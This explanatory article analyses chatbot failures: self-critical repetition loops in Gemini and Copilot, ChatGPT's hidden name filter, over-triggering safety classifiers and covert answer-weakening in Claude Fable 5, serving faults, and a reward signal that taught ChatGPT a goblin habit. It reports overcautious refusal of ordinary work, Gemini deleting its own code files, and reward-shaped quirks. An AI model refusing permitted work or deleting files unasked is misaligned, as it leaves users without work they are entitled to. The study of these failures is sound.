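Length can't explain the emoji case, because Copilot went wrong in its first reply. A better explanation is that, as in the seahorse loop, the model's own mistake became part of the text it was continuing. Copilot had promised not to use emojis and then used one, so the text showed someone hurting a person who had begged them not to. An apology is a natural next step, but a chatbot that tends to decorate friendly messages may well put an emoji in the apology too. After several such accidents, the speaker is more believable as cruel than as careless. The seahorse loop differed in that the user had not described each mistake as an injury.

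A reporter at Digital Trends tried the prompt repeatedly, and the results fit this account. Copilot spiralled when its reply included an emoji. When the reply had none, Copilot closed the conversation and asked for a new topic. It also handled requests to avoid commas or to answer only in exclamation marks well, perhaps because it was less likely to break these rules by accident. These trials were informal, and the replies with an emoji might have differed in other ways from the start. Microsoft could have run a cleaner test by deleting the first emoji from a bad reply and letting the model continue from there.

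Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) ran a similar test with despair in *Gemma Needs Help*. They took replies in which a model had become despairing, cut off the last 200 tokens, reworded the rest and gave it to several models to continue. No model consistently recovered. Even a version of Gemma that they had retrained to stay calm remained highly distressed in 38% of its continuations. This is good evidence that a model tends to continue in a tone already present in its reply, although the test did not involve Copilot or hostility towards a user.

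### Why loops sustain themselves

The 86 repeats of "I am a disgrace" have a simpler explanation, which also applies to text with no emotion in it. Each repeat makes another more likely. In an invented example, a model has written a sentence once and has a 50% chance of writing it again. The third column multiplies the chances together, and the last column shows what would happen if the chance stayed at 50%:

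| Copies so far | Chance of another | Chance that the loop reaches that next copy | If the chance stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 95% | 38% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 99% | 37.6% | 6.3% |
| 5 to 85 | 99.9% each time | 34.7% (86 copies) | practically zero |

Most loops that end do so almost at once. One that reaches five copies has a 92% chance of reaching 86.

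Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this rise in eleven open models by giving them sentences repeated up to 200 times. The odds in favour of the next repeated token climbed steeply over the first few copies, then kept rising slowly in most models. By the end, typical odds ranged from about 400 to 1 in one small Llama model to tens of millions to 1 in Gemma 2 9B.

The software that picks tokens can also make it impossible for a loop to end. If one token's probability alone reaches the top-p sampling threshold, the software discards every other token. With a 95% threshold, the loop in the table could not end after the third copy, because a sentence with a 95% chance of being repeated can't contain a token with a lower chance. It would run until the reply reached its maximum length. With a 90% threshold, between 71% and 100% of Chen and Wang's test passages were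 stuck in this way by the last ten copies, depending on the model. Without a threshold, none were. Removing the threshold is still a poor fix, because the software picks a very likely token almost every time anyway. At a fairly low temperature, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the maximum length in 53 of 360 replies without a threshold and in 59 with its usual settings.

There is less agreement about why models learn to repeat in this way. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetition in the training text with explanations based on the trained model itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues showed that small models can learn to loop from very little repetition in their training text. They trained the models to find paths through a simple network of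 points. When one training example in 1,000 was a pure loop, the chance of continuing a loop rose towards 100% as the loop went on. Without those examples, the chance stayed about the same.

The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations with two speech models. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

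A difficult task can start the loop. Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest. When the software always took the most probable token, one small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems but only 13% of the easiest. They attribute this to a choice between making progress and repeating earlier work. Suppose the right next step should have a probability of 70% and restating something should have 30%. If the model can't tell which of five steps is right, it gives each of them 14%, so restating becomes the most probable choice. Gemini was stuck on a bug it could not fix, but it could always announce another failure.

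Raising the temperature makes the model choose other steps more often, but it doesn't make it better at identifying the right one. In the path-finding task, a model at a higher temperature still needed 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect one would need 24.6.

Developers can also lower the scores of words the model has already used, but this damages ordinary sentences. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) gives the example of a strong penalty turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". Chen and Wang instead count how often the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens, and increase the penalty exponentially with the count. Across five models and 1,800 replies, this cut the loops that ran to the limit from 319 to one, and it did not reduce mathematical accuracy on the two models they checked. But on copying tasks, where the user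 wants repetition, those two models succeeded 138 times out of 320 with the penalty, compared with 246 without it.

### Why despair in particular?

None of this explains why Gemini got stuck calling itself a disgrace. A model could just as easily get stuck repeating a neutral sentence such as "Let me check the file again."

Soligo and colleagues tested nine models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Grok, and Google's Gemini and open Gemma models. Most tests used number puzzles with no solution, and a simulated user rejected every answer. A judge model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight turns, over 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had reached 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself, apologising in one reply for its "frankly astounding inability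 to solve this puzzle", though it stayed coherent.

Post-training appears to cause much of the difference. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally likely to continue a reply in a distressed way. When the researchers gave the models a calm opening to continue, the post-trained Gemma produced highly frustrated text in 6% of cases, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

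Reassuring the model in the prompt helped, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Training it on examples of calm replies failed completely. Training it to prefer the calm reply in each of 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%, without lowering scores in mathematics or reasoning. The improvement carried over to questions unrelated to number puzzles.

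All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which competes with Google, and a Claude model did the scoring. But a second judge from OpenAI largely agreed with the scores, and the difference between the model families is too large for a small bias to explain. The inference from Gemma to Gemini is weaker, because nobody outside Google can examine or retrain Gemini's base model.

### Do the companies' explanations fit?

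Microsoft's explanation of Sydney was the most useful of the four. The company linked the behavior to chats of 15 or more questions and gave two possible causes: the model lost track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected the user's tone. The later research supports the second cause better than it supports length alone. Microsoft also had reason to think a limit would bother few people, because it reported in its notice of the change that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

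The limit kept people away from the conditions that brought Sydney out, but it did not change the model. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a choice of tones. When it raised the limit again, to eight, it also made a change closer to the suspected cause. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words, search results and its own replies. By September 2023 the limit was 30, and a Microsoft employee quoted by Search Engine Roundtable wrote that nobody reached it. The higher limits suggest that Microsoft had become more confident in the model, but they don't show which change was responsible.

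Microsoft's 2024 statement about crafted prompts is only partly right. The PTSD message does look like a provocation, because it contained emojis and set up a countdown to the user's death. But it asked only for a reply without emojis, and a model that obeyed would have written something harmless, so it is hard to see which safety system the request was meant to bypass. The statement fits Fraser's question even less well. If the published messages are complete, Fraser asked something that a person in real distress might ask, and Microsoft was wrong to say that people would not see such replies in normal use. The five-turn limit from 2023 would not have helped, because a single message was enough.

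Google did not blame the student, and Windows Central saw no sign of provocation. But Google's word "non-sensical" poorly describes the reply, which was grammatical, addressed to a human and consistently cruel. Drift is also an unconvincing explanation, because practical requests like homework questions kept models in character in the Assistant Axis experiments. The model may have generated a very unlikely opening by chance and then continued in the same voice. With enough users, even extremely rare replies will appear, and Google may have had no way to reproduce this one. If so, it could have told the public that it did not know the cause.

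The description "infinite looping bug" fits the 86 identical sentences well, but not the escalating list of disgraces before them or the June message in which Gemini gave up. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* reports that the June user's screenshot also showed Gemini had deleted the code files it had made. A fix that only stopped repetition would not have prevented the escalation or the June failure.

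A Google DeepMind spokesperson later said the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already released updates, Windows Central reported. Google did not explain what the updates changed. Soligo and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Flash apologising in the same style in a later study, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released after the August updates. Google may have fixed the loops by then, but it had evidently not removed the self-criticism from every version of the model.

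## When is the fault in the software around the model?

Gemini's self-criticism probably came from its training, but a chatbot can also fail while the model inside it works normally. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that when people asked who that was, ChatGPT began to answer, stopped partway, deleted everything it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response."

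Someone raised the puzzle on Reddit on 26 November, and it spread over the following weekend. Users soon found other names with the same effect. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported two of them, the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The others were the CNBC presenter David Faber, the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the Italian lawyer Guido Scorza.

Many people are called David Mayer, so users began to guess which one was involved. A popular guess was David Mayer de Rothschild, whose banking family is the subject of many antisemitic conspiracy theories. But ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", and Rothschild told the Guardian that he had never asked for his name to be removed. Another guess was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the mix-up disrupted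 the historian's travel, banking and academic letters for years. OpenAI would not tell The New York Times whether this was related to the block (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024).

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, which made the block sound deliberate. It then said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it was working on a fix. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI had a tool for blocking certain names and this name had ended up on its list by mistake. OpenAI did not explain how the mistake happened.

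ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again by Monday 2 December, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* confirmed after the fix that the five other names still stopped it, so OpenAI had unblocked only the name that had become famous.

### Why a reply that stops midway points to a filter

ChatGPT wrote a normal reply as far as the name "David Mayer", and then the app replaced it with a fixed message. A simple program could do this by comparing the reply with a list of names after each new token. If the reply so far was "The person you mean is David", adding "Mayer" would complete a match, and the program would stop the model and clear the screen. By contrast, a filter that checks the user's message can act before any of the reply appears, and a model that has learned to refuse writes its refusal as ordinary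 text, with wording that varies between attempts.

Two experiments support this explanation. 404 Media reports that the error also appeared when users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A simple filter on the user's message would have missed the reversed name, but ChatGPT had to write it the right way round to answer. In the other, Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped there too, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Typing the name normally also caused the error, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was checking users' messages as well, because a reply about a person usually repeats the name.

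Ars Technica also found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the interface that developers use to build on its models. If the models themselves couldn't handle the names, developers should have had problems too. A glitch token is also an unlikely cause, since "David" and "Mayer" are common in ordinary text. The glitch tokens of 2023 mostly made the model write wrong words or evasions, while these names led to the same error message each time.

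After the fix, ChatGPT told The New York Times that it was not sure what had happened, a reasonable answer from a model that can't observe the filter. It gave The Independent a list of possible causes, including privacy concerns and "incomplete datasets".

### Why were these names on the list?

The block on the name "Brian Hood" has the best-supported explanation. In early 2023, ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood was among those found guilty in a bribery case at a company owned by Australia's central bank. Fortune (2023) reported that Hood had worked there but, according to his lawyers, had alerted the authorities to the bribes. He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements. A Techdirt reader noticed about a month after the threat that ChatGPT broke on Hood's name, and Ars Technica found the same failure in mid-2023. These reports date the block to soon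 after the complaint, well before anyone was looking for a pattern.

The other names fit less well:

| Name | Known complaint or request | Did the name stop ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false bribery claim | Yes |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote in 2023 about a false claim of sexual harassment | Yes |
| Guido Scorza | Wrote about using EU privacy law to have personal data deleted | Yes |
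| Jonathan Zittrain | None known | Yes |
| David Faber | None known | Yes |
| David Mayer | None known | Yes, until about 2 December 2024 |
| Mark Walters, a US radio host | Sued OpenAI over a false claim of embezzlement | No |

The theory that OpenAI blocked people who complained fits Walters least well, since he was not blocked even though he sued, which is a more serious complaint than writing a column. It also doesn't explain why Zittrain was blocked, because he said that he had not asked to be excluded and did not know why it had happened. Techdirt therefore objected to Ars Technica's claim to know the reasons and called most of them speculation. That seems fair for Zittrain and Faber, but the evidence for Hood is good, and a complaint or a privacy request is at least a plausible reason for Turley and Scorza.

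404 Media also checked whether OpenAI had blocked authors named in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against it, since the lawsuit cites work by both Zittrain and Turley. But the lawsuit cites thousands of authors, and the other names that 404 Media tried caused no error.

Blocking a name is a crude way to stop a false claim because it also blocks everything true about the person. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that OpenAI had dealt with the error by erasing the people it concerned and had never contacted him. The block also left the root cause in place. It did not apply to the API, so the same models could still have invented the same story in a developer's product.

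The block also affected people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Anyone could have kept ChatGPT from reading a web page by adding one of the names to it. A filter that looked for the false claim instead of the name would have avoided most of this, but recognising a claim in any wording is much harder than matching two words.

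In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, repeatedly got the same error when it asked ChatGPT who Turley was, but got a long answer about Nina Jankowicz, one of his political opponents. The test is evidence that the block lasted almost five months after OpenAI fixed "David Mayer". The group took the result as a sign of political bias, but a comparison of two people can't show that, particularly when the blocked names also included a television presenter and an Australian mayor.

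### When "hello" set off a safety filter

Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that judge whether a request or reply is dangerous. Their errors are harder to predict than those of a list of names, which makes the same mistake every time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it. Anthropic warned that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

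Complaints began almost at once. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes a case from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the filter switched Famulare to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one where the only message was "hello!" Another user could not get help editing a security specialist's CV. An immunologist reported that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biological risk.

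According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to the text that Claude Code sends with every message, including its system prompt and tool descriptions. That text, rather than the word "hello", was probably the trigger, which would explain why the classifier reacted to a greeting when Famulare had not opened any files.

The standard text can't be the whole explanation, because then every Claude Code user would have had the same problem. Hyrax reports that the filter reacted to "hello" in six sessions in a row. If each session had an independent 5% chance of setting it off, the chance of six in a row would be about 1 in 64 million. Something particular to Famulare's account or setup must have raised the chance. Famulare could have looked for it by sending "hello" through the API with no tools or system prompt, then adding them back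 piece by piece until the filter reacted.

Anthropic's main figure was that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the company meant to stop, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't show how the triggers were distributed among users. The average would be 4% if one user in 25 set off a filter in every session and nobody else ever did, or if every user set one off in one session out of 25. The complaints from biologists and security workers suggest that the false alarms were concentrated among people whose ordinary work resembled the forbidden subjects.

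The refusal rate was higher on difficult academic questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. In such tests, it ranked at or near the top if Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but significantly lower if refusals counted as failures.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirmed that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It argued that a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic had since rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained it. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85%.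 The company still deliberately blocked virology, toxicology and molecule design. In many of the cases people complained about in June, the filter was therefore working roughly as Anthropic intended, but not when it reacted to "hello".

Fable 5 also had restrictions that users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the system weakened its answers when it detected work on developing leading AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make these restrictions visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that it had been able to release hidden safeguards sooner because it could target them more narrowly, and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

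### Gibberish in reply to ordinary questions

Filters react to particular content, even if the user can't see all of it, but a serving fault can spoil the reply to any message. Users may blame their own wording for the fault. Suppose a fault ruins 16% of replies at random. Someone who rewords a question after a bad reply will get a good one 84% of the time, and may well conclude that the new wording helped.

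On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give nonsensical replies to ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced them to a change that was supposed to improve the user experience. The company explained that the model had chosen "slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens. In technical terms, some inference kernels had produced incorrect results on certain arrangements of graphics processors. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on such a processor.)

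A slightly wrong number can produce a completely wrong word because neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary need not have related meanings. In this invented vocabulary, a fault adds one to each number:

| Intended word | Its number | Number after the fault | Word on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 101 | 102 | violin |
| cat | 103 | 104 | Tuesday |
| sat | 105 | 106 | beneath |
| on | 107 | 108 | mustard |
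| the | 101 | 102 | violin |
| mat | 109 | 110 | seven |

The user reads "violin Tuesday beneath mustard violin seven". The errors in a real reply would be less regular, because once "violin" is in the text, the model may favor musical words, and the fault then turns the next one into something else.

Even a rare fault can spoil most long replies. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a reply of 200 tokens has only about a 13% chance of containing no errors.

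OpenAI's explanation leaves some doubt about which numbers were wrong. A small error in a token's score, as opposed to its number in the vocabulary, would usually do little harm. In the earlier "The sky is" example, lowering the score of "blue" from 5.0 to 4.9 reduces its probability only from 79.8% to 78.1%, and the most likely alternative, "grey", still makes sense. To produce nonsense, the errors must have been large or affected the token numbers themselves. The post-mortem doesn't identify the faulty calculation or give the size of the errors.

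OpenAI announced on its status page at 11:40 p.m. that it was investigating, and seven minutes later that it had found the cause. It declared ChatGPT back to normal after about seven and a half hours. The first bad replies probably appeared before the 11:40 announcement, but the page does not give their time or the number of affected users.

### Three faults in Claude at the same time

Anthropic needed several weeks to find the faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. Its September post-mortem is much more detailed than OpenAI's. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and each needs its own settings and code.

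| Fault | When it began | Models affected | Published scale | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | None given | Change undone on 2 September |
| The most probable token could disappear | Around 25 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | None given | Changes undone from 4 September |

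The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. The problem stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests there, and the worst hour came two days later.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. The rate per request could still be low, because programming tools send many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the requests were not fully independent, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go to the same one. Some users therefore had a run of poor replies while others noticed nothing, and starting a new chat was more likely to help than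 rewording a question in the same one.

The second fault came from a change meant to make the model run faster on Google's chips. The change sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious error. Unlike the routing fault, it affected only Anthropic's own service, not the versions of Claude sold through other companies' clouds.

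The third fault came from mixing two levels of numerical precision. The model calculated its scores in a 16-bit format, which is less precise than the 32-bit format that works better for some operations on Google's chips. A compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits and left others at 16. Two steps could then give different results for which token had the highest score. For example, scores of 5.01 and 5.00 differ in the 32-bit format, but both become 5.00 in the 16-bit format, which can only represent increments of about 0.03 at that size. This mismatch could cause the software to drop the best token from consideration.

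Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed another bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the highest-scoring tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model settings and certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). A reply could therefore depend on how many other people's requests were running alongside it, which no user could see or control. The bug also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method that runs slightly slower.

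Several things delayed the diagnosis. Anthropic's routine tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches the right answer. The company's privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so they had few examples to study. The faults also overlapped, which hid the pattern. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

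Many users had suspected Anthropic of quietly giving them a worse model to save money at busy times. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check the denial directly, but the company's explanation accounts for details that cost-cutting would not, such as Thai characters in English replies. It accounts less specifically for general complaints that Claude had become worse, which could also have had other causes.

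How quickly each company responded mostly depended on how visible its fault was. ChatGPT's gibberish was obviously wrong, but slightly worse code looks much like the mistakes that models make every day.

xAI's account of the gibberish that its chatbot Grok produced in August 2026 was much thinner than either post-mortem. When a company publishes so little, users have to rely more on tests of their own.

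### How can someone outside the company tell the causes apart?

No single test is enough, but a few cheap ones rule out most of the possibilities:

| Test | Filter | Serving fault | Fault in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same message in several new chats | Usually the same result each time | Some attempts fail and others work | Fails at a fairly steady rate |
| Send unrelated, ordinary messages | They work | Some of them fail too | They work |
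| See what replaces the normal reply | A fixed message, a blank or another model's answer | Wrong words, stray characters or lower quality | Odd text of a recognisable kind |
| Use the API instead of the app | The problem may vanish or carry a label | The result depends on which servers answer | The problem remains if the settings match |
| Try the same model version again later | Changes when the company changes its rules | Stops once engineers undo the fault | Remains |

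Sending unrelated messages is the most useful test for a suspected serving fault, but it can take many messages. At the 16% rate of Claude's worst hour, 18 independent requests give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At the original rate of 0.8%, it takes about 375 requests to reach the same chance. The tester should start a new chat for each request, because requests in the same chat may all go to the same server. A judge should then compare the replies with older ones to the same questions, without knowing which came from the suspect period, because people who expect a decline tend to find one.

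Changing the spelling of a trigger does little to show whether a filter or a glitch token caused the failure. Writing "D-a-v-i-d M-a-y-e-r" would get past a filter that looks for the exact name, but hyphens would also break up a glitch token, so either problem would disappear. The output with the normal spelling is better evidence. A filter typically lets the model write sensible text and then cuts it off, while a glitch token makes the model itself write the wrong thing.

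Developers can sometimes tell from the record of a request whether the fault is in the software around the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Fable 5's filters block a request, the API returns an empty reply, the stop reason "refusal", and a label for the subject, such as "cyber". In the documentation's example, the model received 412 tokens and generated none, so the filter had acted before the model wrote anything. The API still reports the request as successful, so software that checks only for errors could show the user a blank reply, which would look like a fault in the model.

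A second model can serve as a control. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that sent harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. If Fable's filter blocks a question about cell biology that Opus answers, the question is unlikely to be the problem. According to the paper, Anthropic can adjust the filter at any time without changing the model, so such results apply only to the day of the test.

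A filter that passes requests to a weaker model can be hard to tell from a serving fault, because the user gets a fluent but worse answer. Anthropic promised to notify users of these switches, but Famulare described the one in Claude Code as silent. Fable 5's hidden restrictions were even harder to detect, because the answer came from the expected model and carried no label. A user could have found them only by comparing many answers about AI development with answers to equally difficult questions on other subjects, and might still have concluded that the model was bad at AI development.

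Open models allow a much better test, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the same weights without the company's filters or servers and send them the same tokens. If the odd behaviour still appears, the fault is very probably in the model. If it doesn't, the tester can add the chat template, the system prompt and any filter one at a time until the behaviour returns.

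## How can training give a chatbot a strange habit?

Between November 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex mentioned goblins more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to rewards in post-training. A glitch token or serving fault was an unlikely cause, because no rare word or broken message triggered the mentions and the replies were otherwise normal.

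OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming at the time, and a word can still be rare after its use nearly triples.

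The habit may be older than that. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, found goblins and gremlins in its author's chats going back to GPT-4o, and suggested that the model had learned the words from Tumblr, where people call themselves things like "art goblin". This could explain where the words came from, but not why they became much more common in later models.

The increase became obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the user pants2 asked for an explanation in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One person replied that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine", and that such a metaphor conveys a lot of meaning in one word. OpenAI began a second investigation.

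### One personality, two-thirds of the goblins

ChatGPT users could choose between several personalities, each with its own system prompt. In the prompt for "Nerdy", OpenAI told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention any creatures.

Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives the difference in rates:

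(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. If 10,000 responses had 300 mentions, about 200 would be in the 250 Nerdy responses and the other 100 in the remaining 9,750.

OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration alone doesn't show that training was at fault, because a playful prompt might bring out more goblins in any model. A comparison of two versions is more informative. Learn AI Repeat's *ChatGPT Goblins*, a newsletter article, gives the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality:

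| Personality | Change | GPT-5.4's rate as a multiple of GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more common the Nerdy prompt made goblins in GPT-5.2. If the 78-fold gap applies to GPT-5.4, and most other responses used the default personality, the gap in GPT-5.2 was about 78 × 1.64 ÷ 39.8, or a little over three. Unless OpenAI also rewrote the prompt, something in the training between the two models must account for most of the difference.

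### How OpenAI found the reward

Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Each signal measures something different, such as an answer's correctness, safety or style. OpenAI used one signal to encourage the Nerdy personality, and applied it only when the model had the Nerdy prompt.

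The investigators used Codex to compare replies from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. They kept the task the same because some tasks might both prompt mentions of goblins and tend to earn high scores. The Nerdy signal stood out at once, scoring the replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

If there were no real preference, replies with creatures would come out ahead in about half of the datasets by chance. OpenAI did not state how many datasets there were, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with creature replies ahead in 16. If those 21 were independent, creature replies would come out ahead in 16 or more by chance only about one time in 75, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely. The preference was therefore probably real, but the percentage does not measure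 its size, because it counts how often the creature replies scored higher and not by how much.

It is also unclear whether the signal rewarded the goblins themselves or the kind of writing that tends to contain them, which is probably playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have checked by changing "a little goblin" to "a little problem" in the same reply and scoring it again. The answer matters for the repair because, if the signal rewarded playfulness in general, a model that can no longer mention goblins may start overusing another word.

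The reward explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but people who had never chosen that personality were getting them too. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of samples with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.08% of samples without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the Nerdy prompt to those without it.

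This kind of transfer is plausible because a model uses the same weights for every reply. When training makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt, it changes weights that also affect replies without the prompt. The Nerdy signal never scored those replies, so it didn't penalize goblins in them.

But the two rates could also have risen together because of a common cause, such as another part of training that favoured goblins in both settings. One reward signal stood out clearly, which is evidence against a common cause but doesn't rule it out. The direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their ordinary replies. OpenAI describes no such experiment in its post, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

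The newsletter's figures also don't fit very well with the habit spreading equally to every personality, since mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under the default. Training samples differ from real chats, so both sets of numbers could be right. The increase was largest in the styles that sound most like Nerdy, and the two businesslike styles had no increase, so a habit learned in one setting may spread mainly to settings that resemble it.

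### From a rewarded reply to a training example

A habit can spread through supervised fine-tuning, which companies use as well as reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies, and earlier models write many of those examples. OpenAI described a loop in which playful replies earn higher rewards, some of those replies mention goblins, and the model learns to mention goblins more often. Some of its replies then become examples for later training, which makes the model even more likely to write about goblins.

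An invented example shows how fast this can go. Suppose 2% of a model's replies mention a goblin, and the company is twice as likely to choose a reply as a training example if it does. The next model learns to mention goblins as often as the examples do, and the process repeats:

| Round | Preference continues | Preference ends after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
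| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 7.5% |

In the last column, the habit stops growing when the preference ends, but it doesn't shrink, because each new model still learns from the old examples. A company that removes a faulty reward must also clean the data that the reward has influenced.

OpenAI found evidence for one link in this loop. When it searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, the model after GPT-5.4, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which it classed as tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not say how many examples it found, and without the data, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the habit came from them and how much from the reward itself.

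### The instruction that users found

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

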